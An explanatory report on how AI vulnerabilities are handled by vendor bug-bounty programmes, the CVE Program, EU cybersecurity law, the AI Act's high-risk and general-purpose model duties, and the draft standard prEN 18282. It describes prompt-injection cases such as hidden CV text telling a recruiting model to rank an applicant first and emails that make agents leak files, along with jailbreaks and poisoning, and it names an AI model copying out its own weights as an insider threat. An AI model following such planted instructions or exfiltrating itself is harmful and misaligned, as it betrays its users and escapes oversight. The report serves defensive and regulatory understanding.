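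In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, Palo Alto Networks prefers to bring standards for AI vulnerabilities into the CVE Program. Companies already have tools and staff that work with CVE records and might ignore a new list. The firm sells such tools, but the concern is reasonable.

### What developers accept

Microsoft pays between $100 and $30,000 for flaws in Copilot and requires each report to demonstrate an effect on security. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lists prompt injection itself as ineligible under its Copilot programme because it already knows about the technique, so a researcher has to show what the injected instruction achieved. For its coding agent, GitHub asks for evidence that the agent reached something outside the repository, or project folder, it was working on, or that the agent's changes went through without the required review.

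OpenAI runs separate security and safety programmes and can move reports between them. The safety programme accepts reports of flaws that pose real risks but are not security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injections that make an agent leak a user's data or take a harmful action, and ways to evade account bans. General jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological weapons.

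Google took a similar approach when it launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It offered money for reports of attacks that make an assistant act against its user or send private data to an outsider, but asked people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools in its products. Anthropic handles conventional security flaws under its disclosure policy and has paid for jailbreaks separately. In May 2025 it offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a new safety system.

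These policies mostly offer bounties for the same flaws but classify them differently. If an email can make an agent leak its user's files, Microsoft would classify the flaw as a security vulnerability, while OpenAI could classify it as a safety issue. The classification may affect which team handles the flaw and whether it gets a CVE identifier.

### The CVE Program's unfinished guidance

The CVE Program has been trying to settle the question since 2024. That December, a board member warned that outside organisations might define the Program's role in AI if the Program did not. In January 2025, a working group was drafting the Program's position (CVE Board, 2025). By October the group had a draft playbook, which covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads models. The group thought most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025), which is close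 to NVIDIA's view. The board asked for more precise guidance on how vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits differ.

In 2026 the Program turned its attention to flaws that AI finds in other software. Its July forum, summarised by the CVE Program (2026), dealt mainly with the large number of AI-generated reports, and participants described triage as the main bottleneck. They discussed prompt attacks only briefly, among the new risks of using AI. The six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover. The companies must have people validate the findings and must generally defer to vendors that assign their own identifiers. The pilot gives AI companies more influence in the Program, but it leaves open whether jailbreaks of their own models qualify for identifiers.

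### What the legal definitions include

A CVE identifier is useful evidence that a flaw is a vulnerability, but neither a vendor nor the CVE Program can decide what "vulnerability" means in a statute. The EU's definition is wider than Microsoft's. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a digital product that a cyber threat can exploit. NIS 2 uses almost the same words for technology products and services. EU law defines a cyber threat as anything that could harm information systems, "the users of such systems and other persons".

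EchoLeak clearly fits the definition. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon might fit too, because its victims are "other persons". A vendor could reply that the word "and" requires some harm to systems as well, and that these are cybersecurity laws, while dangerous advice from a model is not a breach of its security. The vendor's reading seems more natural, but the text leaves room for a regulator to disagree. If the regulator is right, NIS 2's requirement to handle vulnerabilities would cover some jailbreaks, and the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting could cover them too.

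American definitions tend to be narrower. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 defines a security vulnerability as something that could help defeat a security control, which it defines as a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A model's refusal to explain how to make a poison protects none of these. A developer that warned its competitors about a jailbreak might therefore lack the Act's legal protection.

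A very broad definition would also cause trouble. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If a model's general susceptibility to prompt injection counted as such a vulnerability, no company could lawfully sell an email assistant built on today's language models. Regulators will probably have to treat each working attack path as the vulnerability. A manufacturer would then have to close a path like EchoLeak's before selling the product, but would not have to guarantee that nobody could find another.

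## 2024 to 2028: European testing and security duties for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act of 2024 contains the EU's most detailed rules on testing and securing AI. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to test them before sale, make them resist certain attacks, fix any that fall short and report serious harm. Most of these duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026, days before they were due to start. They will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

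A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and the rules for these uses start in December 2027. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. AI is generally high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The rules for these systems start in August 2028.

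An ordinary email assistant is usually not high-risk, even if a planted instruction can easily hijack it. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and CVs can also contain hidden instructions.

### Testing before sale

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must repeat the process as it learns how the system performs in use. For the vendor of a recruiting program, one foreseeable risk is that an applicant's résumé includes a line in white text telling the model to rank them first.

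The vendor must set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", then test the program against them before selling it. Such thresholds suit attacks on AI, which tend to succeed only some of the time. The vendor could decide, for example, that hidden text may change a ranking in at most one of 500 attempts. Article 9 sets no threshold of its own and does not mention red teaming. It also allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable, but does not define how much is acceptable.

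For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, providers assess their own compliance, and no outside body checks the system before sale. The provider chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. It must document all this, and an authority can later demand the documents, so a lenient threshold could still cause problems for the provider.

### The attacks named in Article 15

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle. Robustness here means coping with errors and unexpected conditions. Cybersecurity concerns attackers. Under Article 15(5), high-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities and so change how they are used, what they produce or how well they work. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond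 to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, or tampering with pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data
- "model flaws", which the Act does not define

Prompt injection is not on the list. An instruction hidden in a CV is an input designed to make the model err, so it probably counts as model evasion. Even if it doesn't, the general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs would cover it.

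The provider must tell its customers, in the instructions for use, what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it has tested for. An employer could use this information to compare two recruiting programs if both providers measured the same thing. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will also count as meeting those of Article 15, as far as the provider's declaration under that act covers them.

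### Monitoring and correction after sale

Once the program is on the market, Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on its performance under a written plan. The vendor might search its logs for CVs with hidden text, or ask employers about strange rankings. Monitoring is harder if employers run the program on their own computers, because the vendor depends on the data they send.

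Article 20 requires a vendor that has reason to think its program does not comply with the Act to immediately bring it into compliance, disable it, withdraw it or recall it. The vendor must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the employers using the program.

This duty depends on whether the system complies, not just on whether it has a flaw. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of security, so a program may comply even if an attack using hidden text occasionally succeeds. Suppose the attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts until someone publishes a better wording that succeeds once in ten. Even though the model hasn't changed, the vendor would now struggle to call the program's security appropriate. The vendor might not have to retrain the model, because stripping invisible text from every CV before the model processes it could be enough.

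### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
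- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

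| Harm | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and add to it later. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This can conflict with the urge to patch at once, so a provider that finds an attack in progress would do well to call the authority and keep a copy of the system as it was before repairing it. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15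 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A security incident is not always a serious incident. If hidden text moves one dishonest applicant to the top of a list, the attack has succeeded but has probably caused none of the four results. If the same weakness let an applicant read other people's files, the third result might apply, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

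Article 73 does not require vendors to report a flaw that has caused no harm, even if the flaw is severe and the vendor knows how an attacker could use it. The definition covers only an incident or malfunction that leads to harm, so a weakness found only in the vendor's own tests does not qualify.

Article 20 may still require the provider to report such a flaw. A provider that learns its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable must investigate the causes and inform the authority of the problem and its corrective action, even if nobody has been hurt. A flaw that lets an outsider make a hospital program miss tumours would probably meet this test, but one that lets hidden text occasionally fool a recruiting program might not. The provider must act immediately, but Article 20, unlike Article 73, sets no deadline in days.

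### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, with a reporting template. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, and that industry had complained about the confusion.

According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft treats an indirect link between an AI system and the harm as sufficient to require a report. If an AI system gives a wrong medical analysis and the patient is harmed only after a doctor acts on it, the provider must report. The same applies if a lender refuses a loan because of a flawed AI assessment. By this logic, if a criminal poisoned a medical model and a patient was harmed as a result, the provider would still have to report it, even if a doctor had made the final decision.

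This guidance still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*. At the end of May 2026, the European Commission's page *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still presented the text as a draft. Even a final version would only show how the Commission interprets the Act, and a court could interpret it differently.

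### Where "robustness" and "cybersecurity" are unclear

To comply with Article 15, a provider has to know what to measure. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compared the article with machine learning research in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* and found that several of the article's terms have no settled meaning or measure.

The AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness and deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity, but the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity to include both. The difference matters because a certificate under the 2019 act can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

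The two requirements also differ in strictness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers have more control over errors than over attacks. The result is still odd, because the same weakness in a model can fall under either standard. If an accidentally smudged scan of a CV confuses the recruiting program, the stricter standard applies, but if the applicant smudged the scan on purpose, the more lenient one does. The vendor may not be able to tell whether the smudge was deliberate.

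Jailbreaks are another uncertain case. Nolte and colleagues place them closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. But Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a person who jailbreaks a system through their own account has permission to use it. The text also allows a regulator to argue that this permission doesn't extend to bypassing the system's safeguards.

Robustness is difficult to measure even where the terms are clear. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on normal data with its accuracy on altered data, so the result depends on how they define accuracy. Suppose a program correctly reads 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a tumour. An attacker then alters some images so that the program misses 20 tumours. Its overall accuracy falls only from 100% to 98%, but the share of tumours it finds falls from 100% to 60%. The Act lets the provider choose the metric, and the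 provider has an obvious reason to choose overall accuracy.

Most research tests models, whereas the AI Act regulates whole systems, including their databases, filters and user interfaces. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results, but there is no agreed method for doing so.

Systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither word. One could measure consistency by how much a system's accuracy varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable, and the acceptable amount depends on the use. Security is harder to keep consistent, because an unchanged system can become less secure when attackers learn something new.

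Article 15 distinguishes "AI-specific" vulnerabilities from others without explaining the difference. Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that the model is replaced with a program that follows fixed, human-written rules. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. For example, a model that screens CVs might follow an instruction hidden in one, but a program that only counted years of experience would ignore it, so this vulnerability is AI-specific. A stolen administrator password would work against either system, so it is not an AI-specific vulnerability.

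### How the draft standard tries to answer

The Act's drafters expected technical standards to fill such gaps. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. *prEN 18282* (2026), their draft European standard on security, closely follows the wording of Article 15(5). It covers the same five headings, each with measures for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. A separate clause deals with threats to generative AI.

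The draft defines prompt injection, which the Act does not mention, and distinguishes instructions typed directly into a system from instructions hidden in material the system reads. It defines direct injection as an attack that makes a system act "contrary to its intended use", which would cover many jailbreaks.

The draft also defines a model flaw, a term that Nolte and colleagues had criticised as vague, asking whether it meant only coding errors. In the draft, a flaw can also come from design choices or from too few constraints on the model's behaviour. But the draft defines a flaw as a weakness "that is exploited", and then notes that flaws exist independently of attacks. The note makes more sense, because if a weakness counted only once someone had exploited it, a provider would have no flaws to look for before sale.

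Clause 7 sets out a process for identifying vulnerabilities, describes the AI-specific vulnerabilities it covers, and links each one to threats and measures. For the recruiting program, a provider would record that the model cannot reliably distinguish a CV's contents from instructions, link this to the threat of a dishonest applicant, and choose a measure such as stripping hidden text.

Clause 11 covers testing and makes explicit what Article 9 leaves out, including red teaming and separate tests for poisoning and for confidentiality attacks. It also specifies points in the life cycle that trigger testing, which makes the requirement for consistent performance somewhat more concrete. Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, has the provider identify the relevant attacks and then design and run the tests. It also addresses assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. An attacker with a copy of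 the model's weights can search for inputs that fool it far more efficiently than one who sees only its answers, so a system might pass a test against the second and fail against the first.

Clause 11.9 sets out acceptance criteria, which should help a provider decide whether a test result is good enough. According to the draft, the standard provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. But this clause takes up less than a page, so it can hardly contain a pass mark for every kind of system and attack. Another principle in the draft lets providers use alternatives to techniques that are not reasonably attainable, if they justify this in their documentation. This flexibility is sensible because a hospital program and a recruiting program need different thresholds, but it leaves much of the judgement to the provider. An authority could use the standard to see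 how a provider reached its threshold, but probably not to determine whether the threshold was right.

The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, so a company could follow it fully and still leave its servers unpatched. Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, a restriction academics have criticised, while the draft's scope also includes organisational ones. But the draft lists its organisational controls in an annex of recommendations, so providers could treat that list as optional.

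### The standard's present status

Nobody can yet rely on prEN 18282. National standards bodies began a twelve-week ballot on it on 7 May 2026, according to the Serbian body's catalogue entry, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026). Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed it as under development in September. By then EN 18286, the quality management standard, was no longer marked as a draft. Publication of prEN 18282 is planned for 12 January 2027.

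Members of CEN and CENELEC normally vote on a draft standard twice, but the two organisations have created an exception for AI standards. A draft that passes the first ballot can skip the second, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If prEN 18282 skips the second ballot, the published text could keep problems that members have already pointed out, perhaps including its definition of a model flaw.

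Once published, prEN 18282 will have the force of a harmonised standard only if the European Commission also cites it in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission cites a standard only after reviewing it and finding that it accurately reflects the Act. Until it is cited, prEN 18282 is useful mainly as a plan for testing.

### Why the EU postponed the rules

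Late standards were the main reason for the delay. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. A timeline presented to the Council of the EU shows that the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start, and that the first standards were expected only in the second half of that year. Providers would have had to comply before the standards explaining how to do so were available.

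In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start date of the rules to the availability of standards and other guidance. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reports that Annex III systems would have had to comply six months after the Commission found that adequate guidance existed, and Annex I systems a year after. This would have prevented the rules from starting long after the standards were ready. But companies would not have known the date in advance, and the Commission could have moved it forward.

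The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It sets fixed new dates, giving Annex III systems 16 more months and Annex I systems 12. According to its preamble, the extension was needed because standards were late and some countries were slow to set up authorities and assessment procedures, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected.

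The Omnibus takes most AI in machines, such as factory robots, out of the Act's high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, including those on monitoring and serious incidents, as the legal guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains.

### Was the delay justified?

The case for delay is strongest for small providers. A large company can pay lawyers and security specialists to work out what an appropriate level of cybersecurity is, and can absorb the expense of a mistake. A company with 30 employees might spend its budget on tests that the final standard does not require, or leave the market. Companies that ignored the rules would also have gained an advantage if the rules had started before countries had authorities to enforce them.

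Critics doubt that more time will solve the problem. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's difficulties lie in its design. The same standards have to serve health care, policing and education, so a rule that works in one field may be close to meaningless in another. Too few notified bodies, which assess products before sale, also have the skills to apply several EU laws to one product.

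The Omnibus partly addresses the shortage by letting bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, from July 2026 to January 2028. That permission ends about six months before the rules for those products start. Bodies that want to continue after January 2028 will need a full designation under the AI Act.

Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warns that the delay could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the high-risk rules. The rules generally do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the Act as adopted, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for a private employer's recruiting program. Software that vendors update often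 may change enough to lose the exemption, but a vendor would have a reason to limit its changes, including some that would improve security.

The most serious effect of the delay seems to be that the AI Act does not yet require providers to test high-risk systems for security. Because the standards were late, providers could not know exactly how much testing was enough, but that doesn't justify letting them do none. Researchers have documented the attacks listed in Article 15 for years. Legislators could have started a basic duty to test and document in 2026 and left the detailed requirements for later. For now, testing of these systems depends mostly on older laws, such as the GDPR's requirement of appropriate security.

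The new dates may also be tight. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027 as planned, less than eleven months will remain for the Commission to review it and for providers of Annex III systems to apply it.

### Whether Article 73 has any effect before December 2027

The Omnibus postponed only part of the Act. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 9, 15 and 20. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also notes that the Omnibus does not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address. Formally, providers of high-risk systems have had to report serious incidents since August 2026.

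But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Until December 2027, the duty therefore arguably applies to no system. The exemption for older systems supports this reading, because a program sold today would generally stay outside the high-risk rules even after they start.

The argument that Article 73 requires companies to report before the main rules begin is weaker. Companies would have to report under a classification that does not yet apply. They would also have to run a reporting procedure even though the duty to have a quality management system, which includes that procedure, has been postponed too. An authority could still argue that Annexes I and III already describe the systems in question, and that legislators who left Article 73 unchanged must have wanted it to have some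 effect. The early reports would also show how these systems fail before the main rules begin.

Article 73 therefore probably has little or no practical effect before 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A provider whose system contributes to a death before those dates might still report it, because reporting takes little effort and the law is unsettled. Other laws may also require a report. Where they impose equivalent duties, Article 73 will require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights once it takes effect.

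### A duty to fix jailbreaks that already applies

The Omnibus also banned AI systems, whatever their risk level, that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems built for that purpose, and other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

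According to the Omnibus's preamble, those safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or others report. For this material, EU law therefore treats a working jailbreak as a defect the provider must fix, although many vendors would not classify it as a security vulnerability. The corrections must be reasonable for the system and how the provider released it, so a company that publishes a model's weights may have to do less than one that runs the model on its own servers.

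The preamble also states that the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming for child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence, so testers still need to check the law of the country they work in before trying to reproduce such a jailbreak.

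## 2025: European duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, the developers of those models have had to test them with simulated attacks, reduce the most severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 55 of the AI Act sets out these duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026.

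### How a model enters the category

Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could have large effects across the EU, for example on public health or security.

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

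The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the capability condition or the provider learns that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Developers usually plan the amount of computation in advance, so the notice may be due before the model is finished. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption by using the model's capabilities to show that it presents no systemic risk.

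A firm that builds an email assistant on another company's model generally has no duties under Article 55, however many people use the assistant. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The four duties in Article 55

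The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires a provider to evaluate its model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing. Red teaming is therefore a statutory duty for these models, whereas the high-risk rules leave it to a draft standard. Providers have to test for systemic risks, not for every flaw. That clearly includes a jailbreak that gets a model to help make a pathogen, which many vendors would not call a vulnerability, but probably not a prompt injection that leaks one person's inbox, which most would.

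The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. This is the closest Article 55 comes to requiring providers to fix flaws, but it does not require them to fix any particular flaw. A provider that could not eliminate a jailbreak might comply by making it work less often and blocking the accounts that used it, if that reduced the risk enough.

Article 55 requires the provider to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty already has practical effect because, unlike the reporting duty for high-risk systems, it does not depend on a postponed classification.

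The remaining duty is to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, such as the data centres that hold its weights. According to the Act's preamble, this protection should consider the circumvention of safety measures as well as leaks, cyberattacks and theft, so legislators apparently saw jailbreaks of these models as partly a security problem.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing or security is enough, or how many days a provider has to report an incident.

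### Testing before release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that sign it can meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

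Signatories must always consider four systemic risks, and must look for others:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Before releasing a model, a signatory must evaluate it with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers must draw out as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could. They must have adequate access to the model, including to a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. The evaluations must also measure how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, which retrain a model to remove its refusals. The Code gives 20 business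 days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

The signatory may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. By the release date, it must normally give the AI Office a report with the reasons for that judgment, its test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling makes it harder for a company to send only its most favorable results.

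### Monitoring after release

After release, the signatory must monitor the model for signs that the risks are no longer acceptable. The Code's examples include paying outsiders who report flaws, collecting incident reports from users and watching public forums for misuse. The signatory must update its report if something materially undermines its reasons for releasing the model. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update at least every six months. If the signatory changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

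A regulator could learn from these updates about a serious flaw that nobody has exploited. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that reliably defeats a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The developer has no serious incident to report, because nobody has suffered harm. But if its case for release depended on those safeguards, the developer would have to reassess the risk and update its report. It would then send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The weak point is the time before approval, because the Code only requires the developer to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time".

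### Outside evaluators and their protection

Before release, a signatory must normally have independent outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own staff. These evaluators must have no financial dependence on the company. The Code allows two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The signatory must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The second applies if the signatory searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

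After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here.

The Code also bars signatories from "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators over their tests or published findings, which should rule out lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully use confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings.

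This comes close to the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but it covers far fewer people. A researcher who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account, without being chosen as an evaluator, gets no protection. The promise appears among the rules on monitoring after release, so it is unclear whether evaluators who test a model before release can rely on it or need a similar promise in their contracts. A company may also delay publication beyond 30 days if disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk, which could mean a very long delay for a dangerous jailbreak with no complete fix.

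### How secure the weights must be

Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code describes them as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. They must also include insiders, from disgruntled employees to an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

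A foreign intelligence service could spend far more than €1 million. Signatories must consider "other expected threat actors", which could include states, but each company decides which ones it expects. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that appropriate security measures depend on the goal. A company that does not expect state attacks can therefore justify weaker defences than one that does, although it must take its model's capabilities into account.

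The Code lists specific measures for weights that the company has not published. They include:

- a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and transit, as appropriate
- explicit authorisation for each person and program with access, checked at least every six months
- background checks on staff who could reach the weights
- frequent red teaming of network and physical access, as appropriate

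A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office.

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, and it ends once the signatory publishes the weights. These limits make sense for systemic risk, because a criminal would have little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. The GDPR would still require the developer to protect any personal data in the weights.

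### When a signatory must report an incident

The Code turns "without undue delay" into the following deadlines for an initial report, except in exceptional circumstances.

| Result of the model's direct or indirect involvement | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model's copying out its own weights | 5 days |
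| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the signatory thinks it reasonably likely that its model contributed. They run from the day it becomes aware of the model's involvement, not from the day of the incident. If a power grid fails in May and the signatory first learns in June that attackers used its model, the two-day deadline starts running in June. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the signatory must send a final report that includes an analysis of the cause.

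The five-day deadline seems to go further than the Act. If someone has stolen a model's weights but not yet used them, the theft may not have caused any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, yet the Code lists it as reportable. Under the Code, however, the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations, so a company that has not signed could argue that it has nothing to report. A signatory would find that harder to argue, having accepted a deadline for reporting such thefts. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves open. The Commission has published a template for the reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, but the template cannot change the Act's definition.

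### The Code's legal standing and its signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider in the category. Providers that sign can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while those that do not must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. However, the Code itself acknowledges that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a harmonised standard would give providers a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not even requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, so no provider has that presumption yet.

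The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objecting to legal uncertainties and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He had a point about the level of detail, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or a five-day deadline. But Meta must still test and secure any model in the category, and it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate without knowing in advance what the Commission will accept.

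### Should developers set their own thresholds?

Signatories must divide each of the four specified risks into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. They must also decide which risks are acceptable, add a safety margin and justify their choices. The Code does not set the tiers itself, so developers could call different thresholds appropriate. One might hold back a model that gives a biology student substantial help with a pathogen, while another might hold back only a model that could guide a complete beginner through the whole process.

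A company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to set the threshold just above the model's abilities. Competition strengthens this incentive, because a cautious developer may lose customers to a rival with looser limits.

In the Code's preamble, Samwald and colleagues argue for flexibility because methods for assessing these models are still developing and companies should be free to use better ones as they appear. A test written into the Code in 2025 could soon become too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, and developers could train their models to pass it. Requiring companies to use state-of-the-art methods raises the standard as research improves.

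The Act's computing threshold supports this argument. As developers train models more efficiently, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can be as capable as earlier models that needed more. The Act requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026.

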